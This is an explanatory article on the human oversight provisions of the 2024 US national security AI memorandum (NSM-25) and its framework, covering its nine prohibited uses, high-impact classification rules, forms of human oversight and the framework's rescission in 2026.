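# Human oversight provisions in the 2024 US national security AI governance framework

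## The 2024 memorandum, its framework and the agencies they bound

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set rules for how United States defense, intelligence and other national security agencies could use artificial intelligence (AI). It prohibited some uses, allowed other risky uses only under conditions that included human oversight, and made specific officials answerable for the results. Human oversight here means that a person approves, supervises or later reviews what an AI system does.

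The framework drew its authority from the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The White House published the framework the same day. Neither document is still in force, because President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

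### What a national security memorandum is

Like an executive order, a national security memorandum is a written directive from the president. It is addressed to the officials who handle defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. Such directives became an important source of policy after the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), and many of them are classified. Their name changes with the president. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump in his first term issued National Security Presidential Memoranda. Biden switched to "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"* (2021) reports. This is why NSM-25 and its replacement, NSPM-11, have different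 prefixes although they are the same sort of document.

Calling NSM-25 a memorandum rather than an executive order has no legal significance. In January 2000 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether a presidential directive carries less weight than an executive order. The department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that the two have the same effect, and that both remain in force after a change of administration unless the text provides otherwise or a later president acts. NSM-25 therefore remained in force for another sixteen months after Biden left office in January 2025, but his successor needed only a signature to end it.

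Congress could have made the rules harder to undo by writing their substance into a statute, which the next president could not revoke alone. It has less power to overturn a directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a president relies on the office's own constitutional powers, the separation of powers may prevent Congress from altering the directive by legislation.

### What NSM-25 was for

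NSM-25 dealt mostly with matters other than human oversight. Biden set three objectives: that the United States lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, that the government use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and that it help build international rules for the technology. Long sections covered visas for skilled foreigners, computing facilities, foreign espionage against AI companies and voluntary testing of commercial models. A classified annex addressed more sensitive matters, including adversaries' use of AI.

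The argument for the memorandum was largely that the government needed to adopt AI quickly. Private companies were building the most capable systems, and a government that adopted them too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". The oversight rules were therefore part of a document that mainly promoted greater use of AI in national security. Section 4.2, which covered governance, required agencies' practices both to enable innovation and to include protections for human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety.

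The same section listed nine kinds of risk, from physical harm to leaks of classified training data. Two concern the people who operate the systems. Operators who do not understand an AI system's limits may be unable to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and poorly trained staff may rely too heavily on its output (automation bias). Section 4.2 then required the framework and set ten elements that it and any successor had to contain. They included a Chief AI Officer in each agency to manage its AI use, a list of prohibited uses, a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses (permitted but risky ones), an annual inventory of those uses, and a process for waiving the practices.

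### Why national security systems had separate rules

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued on October 30, 2023, and which gave AI assignments to agencies across the federal government. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Adviser (the President's assistant for national security affairs) and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a draft national security memorandum on AI. The draft had to cover AI in national security systems and AI for military and intelligence purposes, and include risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. The deadline was in late July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum three months later.

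By then, the rest of the government already had rules for AI. Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office), had issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10, in March 2024 (Young, 2024). It required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and to apply minimum practices to AI that affected the public's rights or safety, but it excluded AI used as a component of a national security system.

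A footnote explained that other policies governed those systems. It listed the memorandum still to come, the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A White House fact sheet of October 2024 called the new rules the "first-ever guidance" of their kind for national security missions. That is fair if it means rules for all the agencies together, but the Pentagon had had Directive 3000.09 since 2012.

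Young's memorandum does not explain further why the systems needed separate treatment, but part of the reason can be inferred. M-24-10 relied heavily on public disclosure. Most agencies had to list their AI uses every year and post a public version online. An intelligence agency can hardly do that, and M-24-10 exempted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from listing uses one by one. The federal information security law of 2014 had also already given the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of certain other agencies their own responsibilities for sensitive systems.

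That law also supplies the definition on which everything else depended. Under the US Code's *44 U.S.C. § 3552* (2018), a national security system is an information system that an agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses or operates and that meets any one of six tests:

- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
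- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission;
- it operates at all times under procedures for information that an executive order or statute keeps classified for defense or foreign policy reasons.

Congress excluded routine business software, naming payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. The exception applies only to the fifth test, so a personnel database under permanent classification procedures still qualifies under the sixth.

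The test depends on what a system does, not who owns it, so the Department of Defense was subject to both sets of rules. M-24-10 would have covered an AI tool that checked the department's travel claims, and the framework would have covered one that sorted intercepted messages. Logistics is on the list of exceptions, but it is hard to classify because supply planning can decide a campaign. An AI tool for moving ammunition could have come under either set of rules, depending on how closely it was tied to command and control.

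### Which agencies and which AI

The framework bound the organizations of eight officials: the Secretaries of Defense, State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, and the Director of National Intelligence, who acted for all eighteen members of the intelligence community. It also bound any other agency that used AI as part of a national security system. NSM-25 called all of these "covered agencies" and gave the department heads 180 days to issue or update guidance for their own components. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

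NSM-25 excluded the Executive Office of the President, which houses the National Security Council staff, from its definition of covered agencies. M-24-10 applied to the Executive Office, but not to national security systems. Neither set of rules therefore covered AI inside a national security system of the Executive Office, even though a sentence in the framework placed all federal AI under one or the other. The gap may have been a drafting oversight, or it may reflect a reluctance to have the President's own staff report to itself.

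Within the covered agencies, the framework applied to both new and existing AI, whether agencies built it, the government bought it, or others developed or used it on the government's behalf. It governed only the functions of a larger system that used or relied on AI. If analysts searched a satellite image archive with an AI tool, for example, the framework covered the search tool and its results, while ordinary information security rules still covered the storage, the network and the login screen.

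A footnote listed six exclusions. The first four follow the scope section of M-24-10 closely:

- regulations about how people outside the agency use AI;
- evaluations of an AI product because its provider is the target of an enforcement or national security action;
- work on standards and tests for general use;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application within the agency;
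- evaluations of a product solely to decide whether to buy it;
- use under controlled conditions to carry out the tests that the framework required.

Agencies had to test a high-impact system before using it. Without the exclusion for testing, the test itself could have counted as a use that required prior testing. The research exclusion covered general work, such as a laboratory's study of image recognition, but it no longer applied once the work was aimed at a tool for the agency's own analysts.

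### The four pillars, and who could change them

The framework arranged its rules in four "pillars". The first sorted AI uses into prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affected federal employees. The second set minimum practices for the last two categories and the terms on which a Chief AI Officer could waive those practices. The third required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses, manage their data and appoint officials to oversee AI. The fourth covered training and policies for holding people accountable for their use of AI.

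Biden assigned approval and periodic review of the framework to the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments meet. The deputies could revise the framework's lists and practices as the technology changed without a new presidential memorandum, but only a president could remove the ten elements that NSM-25 had fixed. NSM-2, a directive of February 2021, had set up the committee's procedures within a structure much like those of earlier presidents, as Bellinger noted in *National Security Memorandum 2* (2021). Trump replaced NSM-2 in his first month back in office through the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), which prevailed over all earlier guidance on the council's organization. The process for amending the framework formally survived because NSM-25 had allowed for "any successor process".

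People outside the government could not enforce the rules, because the framework created no right that anyone could assert in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. NSM-25 ended with the same disclaimer. Such clauses are routine in presidential directives, and NSPM-11 has one too. Someone whom an AI system wrongly flagged as a security threat, for example, could not sue on the ground that the agency had skipped a required test. That person would have needed a claim under the Constitution or a statute, and might never have learned that AI was involved. Enforcement rested with the executive branch, through Chief AI Officers, privacy and civil liberties officers, agency heads and the National Security Adviser.

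### In the loop, supervising, or answering afterwards

Arrangements for human oversight differ a good deal in what the human can stop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what happens when the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can halt, change or override it. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a scale of automation from 2000. At one level, the computer waits for a human to approve its suggestion before carrying it out. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead if the human does not respond.

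Accountability after the fact takes place once a decision has already had its effect. Someone reads the logs, audits a sample or investigates a complaint, and can then correct the system or discipline whoever misused it. Baum and Laux distinguish this from live supervision by whether a person can intervene before the effect, however much time has passed. A weekly review therefore still counts as live supervision if it comes before any output is released.

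The framework used all three kinds of oversight, mostly without naming them. It used the phrase "in the loop" only for nuclear weapons, where it barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to the President's decisions. For estimates of civilian casualties before a strike, it required oversight by trained personnel but did not require someone to approve each estimate before it was used. Its after-the-fact oversight consisted of periodic human reviews, reports of misuse, and mechanisms for holding developers, operators and users to account.

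For high-impact uses in general, agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI. An agency could meet this requirement by having a person approve the system's actions in advance or by giving a person the ability to stop it. The framework alone did not specify whether a particular system had to wait for approval.

The three arrangements can't be ranked simply by how early the human comes in. Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on every output without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared supervisor with a working off switch may protect people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Approval of every decision is the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Supervision depends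 on vigilance, which fades. Review of overall results works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining them according to the stakes, which is roughly what the framework did. It also warns that humans can't approve each action of an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task. Such agents are much more common now than when Biden signed NSM-25.

### Timeline

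- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose section 4.8 called for a national security memorandum on AI.
- March 28, 2024: The budget office issued M-24-10 for federal AI outside national security systems.
- October 24, 2024: Biden signed NSM-25, and the White House published the framework.
- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while NSM-25 stayed in force.
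- April 2025: The Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

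## The nine prohibited uses

NSM-25 required a list of prohibited uses of AI but did not name any. The list appeared in the framework's first pillar, after a general instruction for covered agencies to obey domestic and international law and avoid uses that posed "unacceptable levels of risk". That instruction gave no test for what was unacceptable, so the nine specific bans set most of the practical limits. They were also the strictest rules in the framework. A Chief AI Officer could waive the minimum practices for a high-impact use, but there was no waiver for a prohibited one, as Liang noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

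The White House set out the bans in this order:

| Covered agencies could not use AI to: | Words that limited the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legal rights such as free expression, association and assembly | "based solely on" the exercise of those rights |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" |
| Disadvantage someone because of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability | "unlawfully" |
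| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person | "except for a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff |
| Infer a person's religion, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometrics (bodily measurements such as a face or a fingerprint) | "relying solely on biometrics data" |
| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike | "without" rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel |
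| Decide a person's immigration classification, including asylum, or a person's entry to the United States | "final determination" |
| Produce and distribute reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" to the reader |
| Remove a human "in the loop" from actions behind the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | "critical to informing and executing" those decisions |

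The sentence introducing the list prohibited agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do anything on it, so a violation depended on what the agency was trying to achieve. If a watchlisting tool flagged people of one ethnic group too often because of flaws in its training data, the ban on discrimination would not have applied unless someone wanted that result. The tool would instead have come under the minimum practices, which required agencies to look for harmful bias and reduce it.

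Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, objected to this distinction in US policy on military AI generally. In Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert comments on NSM-25, Chengeta argued that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and that the test is whether a technology may produce it, regardless of intent.

### Bans that depended on purpose

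Five of the bans concerned what an agency wanted to do to people or find out about them. The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights would have stopped an agency from running facial recognition on photographs of a lawful protest only to learn who attended. The ban on suppressing speech covered more active interference, such as using AI to find a critic's accounts to get them shut down illegally. The ban on discrimination would have covered a tool built to give travelers of one religion worse risk scores. It did not include political opinion as a protected trait, although the ban on tracking people for their expression or associations partly filled that gap.

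The bans on inferring emotions and on inferring traits from biometrics targeted techniques more than motives. An agency could not use software designed to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from a photograph of their face, even if the agency had no plan to mistreat anyone. But the biometric ban stopped applying once the software also used a name, a travel history or a list of contacts. The ban on inferring emotions had a looser exception for a "lawful and justified reason", which the framework did not define, giving staff health only as an example. A border agency that wanted software to pick out nervous travelers could have argued that security screening was such a reason.

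Writing in Just Security, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, noted this caveat but still welcomed the ban. He considered emotion detection an "already fraught" technology and had not assumed that the national security agencies would accept any prohibited uses.

### Bans that required a human

In the remaining four bans, the agency could use AI for the task, and the violation lay in leaving out a person. Put positively, they are rules about human oversight:

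- AI could estimate civilian casualties if the agency had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw the estimates and answered for them.
- AI could help with an immigration case if a person made the final determination.
- AI could write an intelligence report by itself if readers could tell that it had.
- AI could support decisions about nuclear weapons if a human stayed in the loop for the critical actions.

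The amount of human involvement varied a good deal. An immigration case could not end without a human decision. The intelligence rule was closer to a disclosure rule than a human check, because it left the checking to readers, who saw the report only after the agency had distributed it and had no power to stop it.

The phrase "intent or purpose" suits these four bans poorly because human oversight usually weakens without anyone planning it. If a backlog leaves immigration officers two minutes for each file and they start accepting every recommendation, the software is in effect deciding the cases. On a literal reading, the agency would not have broken the ban, because nobody intended this. Only the minimum practices, which required steps against automation bias, addressed this problem.

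### Deciding an asylum case and scoring one

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to decide asylum applications, however accurate the system was. The ban covered approvals as well as denials, so an agency could not have AI approve the easy cases and reserve its officers for the hard ones.

It is less clear whether the ban applied when the applicant could appeal to a human. The framework barred AI from acting to "adjudicate or otherwise render a final determination". "Adjudicate" seems to cover a first decision as well as a last one. But an agency could have replied that "otherwise" makes adjudication a kind of final determination, and that a refusal open to human review was not yet final. The stricter reading, which bars AI from making even the first decision, seems better because many applicants would never appeal and the AI's refusal would then stand.

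Using AI only to score an application for credibility, with an immigration officer making the decision, was not prohibited. It was presumably a high-impact use, because the framework presumed high impact for any AI that controls or "significantly influences" an immigration determination. The agency therefore had to test the system, train the officers and provide for appropriate human consideration of its output. The Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, and renew the waiver, but could not waive the requirement that an immigration officer make the final decision.

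That safeguard was weak on its own because the ban did not require the officer to read the file, give reasons or spend a minimum amount of time on it. An officer who followed the score in every case would still have made the final determination.

Both examples also depend on the software being part of a national security system. Otherwise it would have come under M-24-10, the budget office's rules for civilian AI. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out in Just Security that immigration programs could be part of national security AI, but that the public did not know which programs came under which rules.

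### An intelligence report with and without a warning

If an AI system alone researched and wrote a report on a foreign missile program, an agency could not distribute it without a warning that it rested solely on AI output. Even with the warning, the agency had to follow the minimum practices, because the framework presumed high impact when AI was the "sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis". A Chief AI Officer could waive those practices but not the warning.

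The ban covered "reports" as well as analysis, while the high-impact entry mentioned only finished analysis. An automated summary of intercepted messages might therefore have needed only a warning, unless it met the framework's general definition of high impact.

A warning matters because readers judge intelligence partly by where it came from. Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, treats the way intelligence was produced as something to evaluate alongside its accuracy. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) also observes that AI systems increasingly perform tasks that only humans used to do, such as summarizing and forming hypotheses. The White House separately told the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies in NSM-25 to account for "threats to analytic integrity" when they revised their AI policies.

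The framework banned reports based "solely" on AI outputs unless they carried a warning, but it did not state how much an analyst had to contribute for a report to fall outside the ban. An analyst might have avoided the warning by changing a few sentences. Readers would then have taken the report for an analyst's work, although hardly anyone had checked it, which is arguably worse than an AI report with a clear label. A report whose every fact and judgment comes from a model is still based solely on AI outputs after someone has tidied the prose, but an agency in a hurry had reason to treat light editing as enough.

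CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) dates this to 2025, when the framework was still in force. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Defense One's account and describes the report as written without human involvement. If Semafor is right, the framework required a warning. Neither outlet reported whether there was one.

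The ban would not have covered most of Ellis's plans for ordinary work. According to Defense One, Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, while human analysts do the thinking. A report written that way is not based solely on AI, so the ban would not have required a warning, even if the key judgment began as a model's suggestion.

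### How much the bans added to existing law

Read literally, the two bans that contained the word "unlawfully" forbade nothing that had been legal before. An agency may not unlawfully suppress speech, for example, with or without AI. One of the senior officials who briefed reporters the evening before the release seemed to accept this, describing the prohibitions as "not surprising" but clear in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024).

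Some agencies already had very similar rules. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), or Executive Order 14086, prohibited collecting signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) to suppress dissent, restrict the right to a lawyer or disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity and race. It was stricter than the framework in that it did not limit these prohibitions to "unlawful" conduct, but narrower because it covered only one kind of intelligence collection. The order did not depend on NSM-25. In September 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, announced its finding that intelligence agencies had updated their policies to comply with the order (PCLOB, 2025).

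The Department of Homeland Security also had its own rule, a 2019 memo that barred staff from profiling, targeting or discriminating against anyone for exercising First Amendment rights. The passage that Mother Jones (2026) quotes does not contain the word "solely". The department marked the memo "archived" in spring 2025, with a note that it might not reflect current policy. Government lawyers nevertheless cited it in a lawsuit as proof that immigration agents may not do these things.

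Restating the law was still useful because it applied the same prohibitions to every covered agency and gave staff a specific rule to cite when they reported misuse of AI. The officials on the White House call also argued that clear limits would speed up adoption, since agencies experiment less when they are unsure what the law allows. That argument works well for the ban on AI-only immigration decisions, which an engineer can understand and design around, but poorly for the ban on "unlawfully" burdening speech, because the engineer still has to ask a lawyer what is unlawful.

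When the framework was rescinded in June 2026, the bans that added little to existing law lost the least in substance, because that law still applies. The Constitution, for example, still protects speech. The rule that AI-only reports carry a warning and the ban on inferring traits from biometrics applied even when no other law was broken, and both lost their presidential backing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contains no comparable framework. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk promises that the agencies will never use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. Like the old bans on unlawful conduct, this promise adds little to existing law.

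### The objection to "solely"

In July 2024, before the framework existed, civil society groups asked the administration in a letter to identify uses of AI dangerous enough to ban outright (Brennan Center, 2024). The framework included such a list, but several critics thought it too narrow. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in Just Security that agencies could easily get around the ban on tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights by citing another reason, "however vague or unfounded". He said that Homeland Security and the FBI had long done this with similar restrictions. Patel made the same point, and DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found some of the prohibitions narrowly drafted.

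An agency that wanted to monitor the members of an antiwar group could cite one member's old arrest for vandalism or another's trip abroad, and protected activity would no longer be its only reason. The Brennan Center counted at least 12 social media monitoring programs at Homeland Security and argued that they too often targeted protected speech and political movements, while the government's own analyses showed that they rarely achieved their stated aims.

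The word "solely" does serve a purpose. If the framework had barred any tracking that took account of speech, an agency could not have used AI to follow someone who announced a bomb plot online. But the framework could have used wording closer to its own definition of high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a risky decision. A ban on tracking people *principally* because they exercised their rights would have allowed the bomb investigation and still covered an agency that cited a second reason as a pretext.

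Toomey and Patel were writing about an agency's reasons for tracking someone, and neither argued that token human involvement would be enough to avoid a ban worded with "solely". Among the nine bans, token involvement is a problem mainly for the one on intelligence reports, where a light human edit might have removed the need for a warning. The immigration ban did not use "solely", but the word "final" still allowed an officer merely to approve the AI's recommendation.

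Uses that were not banned were still subject to some regulation. Patel found the high-impact rules more interesting than the prohibitions, partly because they covered social media monitoring and facial recognition inside the United States. But the agency itself would usually have decided whether its additional reason for tracking someone was genuine. A qualifier like "solely" is much less dangerous when an outsider decides whether it applies. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) noted that oversight stayed mostly within each agency, with no clear independent mechanism. Toomey, an ACLU lawyer, said in FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* that the agencies "must not be left to police themselves".

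### A minimum that agencies could add to

The framework's text partly addresses the complaint about narrowness. It required department heads to add prohibited categories "as needed" to suit their missions, to publish the additions in unclassified form, with classified annexes where necessary, and to send them to the National Security Adviser. It gave them no power to remove any of the nine, so the list was a minimum for each department, although the Deputies Committee could still have reduced it for everyone. Officials expected the framework as a whole to change. When a reporter on the White House call asked about error-prone commercial AI tools and Americans' data, one official said the framework would need continuous updating.

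Some commentators wanted the revisions to narrow the prohibitions instead. Writing in Just Security, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged officials to keep reviewing the categories so that they did not "unduly" limit useful applications while competitors such as China ignored such limits.

The duty to add categories partly addresses the complaint that the list was too short. A department could, for example, have banned emotion inference without exceptions or required a warning on any report that relied heavily on AI. The duty does less to address the complaint about "solely", because "as needed" left the decision to the heads of the same departments whose conduct worried the critics. A department that valued the flexibility of "solely" had little reason to give it up.

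## How a use came to be classed as high-impact

The nine bans did not apply to most uses of AI in national security systems. Of these remaining uses, only those an agency classed as high-impact and some that affected federal staff had to meet the minimum practices, such as testing and operator training. If an agency wrongly put a risky use outside both groups, it could skip those practices without anyone signing a waiver.

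### A definition and a presumption

Under the White House's general definition, AI was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, national security, democratic values, international norms, or people's rights, liberties and privacy. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The framework also presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of seven listed activities.

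The definition covered a wide range of harms but only a narrow range of roles for the AI. The decision only had to be one that *could* create significant risks, and those risks did not have to fall on anyone in particular. OMB's civilian rules in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, covered threats to rights only where a decision concerned "a specific individual or entity". Under the framework, a model that helped choose which foreign computer networks to attack could be high-impact because a mistake might start a diplomatic crisis.

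The word "principal" narrowed the definition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had added it to the final text of M-24-10, and the framework used the same phrase, "a principal basis". The Security Industry Association told its members in *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) that OMB's final test was narrower than the draft. But "*a* principal basis" meant that a decision could have more than one, so an agency could not escape the definition just by pointing to a second source of information.

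M-24-10 also combined a definition with a list. Some commenters on its draft wanted an exhaustive list instead, and others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that no list could cover every risky use across the government, and that risk depends heavily on context. That reasoning applies at least as well to intelligence and military work, where the uses are no less varied and outsiders can't point out what a list has missed.

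A use could meet one test but not the other. If an officer weighs a risk score alongside five other factors, the score may significantly influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could rule in such cases that a listed use did not meet the definition. The ruling required a documented risk assessment of the particular system, a report to the budget office within 30 days and, where the law allowed, a public summary.

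The framework presumed that listed uses were high-impact. The word "presumed" implies that an agency could rebut this, but the text did not name an official to do so or require a written assessment. This was probably the weakest point in the classification. A Chief AI Officer who waived a minimum practice had to report it to the National Security Adviser within three days, but nothing clearly required an agency to tell anyone when it decided that a listed use was not high-impact. The use would also have been missing from the annual inventory, which covered only high-impact uses.

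The Department of Homeland Security's experience with M-24-10 suggests how much classification could matter. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) described an inventory of 158 uses. Eric Hysen, the department's Chief AI Officer, classed 39 uses as affecting safety or rights. He exempted another 27 by ruling that they did not meet the definitions, although they fell into listed categories, and he issued no waivers for deployed systems. M-24-10 at least required the department to publish those rulings.

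Each covered agency classified its own uses. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, recommended in Just Security that the National Security Council lead a process to review high-impact operations across agencies, but the framework did not create one.

### The seven listed activities

The list was explicitly not exhaustive. It covered:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action;
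- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat;
- determining a person's immigration classification or entry to the United States;
- the activities in Appendix I of M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected U.S. persons or bore on immigration;
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and devices that someone might turn into weapons;
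- operating certain malicious software that lets AI act without human oversight;
- using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis.

The words "real time" and "solely" narrowed the biometric entry. Matching faces in recorded footage was not real-time tracking, and a team that also tracked a target's phone was not relying solely on biometrics. These limits mattered less inside the United States, because Appendix I included biometric identification by law enforcement without either word. They mattered most for foreigners abroad, whom the appendix usually did not cover.

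The entry on threats had no such geographical limit. It applied wherever labelling someone a threat could inform a decision about their safety, liberty, job, immigration status, ability to enter the country or constitutional rights. A use of AI that helped apply the label was covered even if it did not trigger an arrest or a visa refusal.

Appendix I was by far the longest entry, with 14 purposes that OMB presumed to affect safety and 14 that it presumed to affect rights. OMB wrote them for the whole civilian government, so they include detecting cheating by students and screening tenants. Others are routine work for a security agency, such as monitoring social media in investigations, reading license plates, forecasting crime, enforcing sanctions and controlling access to government buildings. The appendix also lists detecting emotions, which the framework banned except for a "lawful and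 justified reason". An agency with such a reason would have been exempt from the ban but still subject to the high-impact rules, at least for uses in the United States or on U.S. persons.

The framework's reliance on another document caused a problem in April 2025, when OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) rescinded M-24-10. Elsewhere the framework referred to M-24-10 "and its successor policies", but the entry in the list named only the old appendix. An agency could have kept using the appendix as a fixed list or treated the entry as empty. The first reading seems better because the framework itself had not changed, but the text did not specify which was correct.

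The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work covered design, development, testing, management and disposal, and extended to chemical and biological data. It applied to material "at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable". This would clearly cover a biodefense laboratory that used a model to design toxins for vaccine research, because the same designs could help an attacker. Read literally, "unintentionally" excludes devices the government intended as weapons, although the general definition would presumably have covered those.

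The malware entry covered software designed to let AI, "automatically and without human oversight", rewrite code in ways that risked unintended behavior, spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. The framework classed such software as high-impact rather than prohibiting it, so agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" even though the software was designed to run without oversight. People can oversee such a program by approving its release, limiting where it can spread and keeping a way to shut it down, but they can't approve each change to the code without defeating the design.

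The intelligence entry applied only when AI was the "sole" producer. A report that a model mostly wrote and an analyst then revised was not on the list, but it could still meet the general definition if, for example, officials relied on it to decide whom to sanction.

The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

### AI that affected federal staff

A separate category protected the government's own people. It covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on individual service members, civilian employees or people with a job offer from the agency. The framework presumed that a use belonged here if it controlled or significantly influenced:

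- hiring decisions, including pay and benefits;
- promotion, demotion or dismissal;
- job performance, or physical or mental health diagnoses and outcomes.

"Significant" is a lower standard than "principal". If a promotion board considers an AI summary of an officer's record alongside interviews and commanders' reports, the summary may well be significant without being one of the main reasons for the result. The rules therefore covered staff in cases where they might not have covered members of the public, and staff got extra protections, such as notice when AI had informed a decision against them. The White House did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that an agency can tell its own employees about an AI system without alerting the target of an investigation.

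The definition mentioned people who already had a job offer, while the presumption covered "hiring decisions", which include rejecting applicants who never get one. An applicant rejected by a résumé filter therefore arguably fell under the presumption but not the definition. Appendix I resolved most of this mismatch by listing pre-employment screening, so a filter used in the United States would have been presumed high-impact anyway.

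The category also excluded many ordinary human resources tools, because they were not part of a national security system and so came under M-24-10.

### When the final decision changed the category

For some activities, such as deciding asylum claims, the role of the human decided whether a use was high-impact or prohibited. The same did not hold across the list:

| Activity | A person makes the final decision | AI makes the final decision |
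|---|---|---|
| Deciding an asylum claim | High-impact if AI significantly influences the result | Prohibited |
| Labeling someone a terrorist threat | High-impact if AI significantly influences the result | High-impact |
| Issuing finished intelligence analysis | High-impact if it meets the general definition | High-impact with a warning to readers, prohibited without one |

The framework prohibited AI from making the final decision on whether a foreigner could enter the country, but not on whether someone was a suspected terrorist, unless the agency was acting for one of the forbidden purposes. A border officer might then have formally refused someone entry based on a label that no human had reviewed. Although the minimum practices required appropriate human consideration or oversight of that label, a Chief AI Officer could waive those practices, but not the ban.

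The Department of Homeland Security had its own, stricter rule. Its January 2025 AI directive prohibited staff from using AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The directive also covered the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025).

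### Three cases near the threshold

Hysen's rulings under M-24-10 are the best public evidence of how an agency applied "a principal basis", even though they concern civilian systems. The department's surveillance towers on the border use AI to tell people from similarly shaped objects. Border agents review every alert before anyone acts, so Hysen ruled that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights. The ruling would have been different if the AI had predicted who belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts had sent out agents automatically. Hysen ordered the towers to meet the minimum practices anyway because of public interest.

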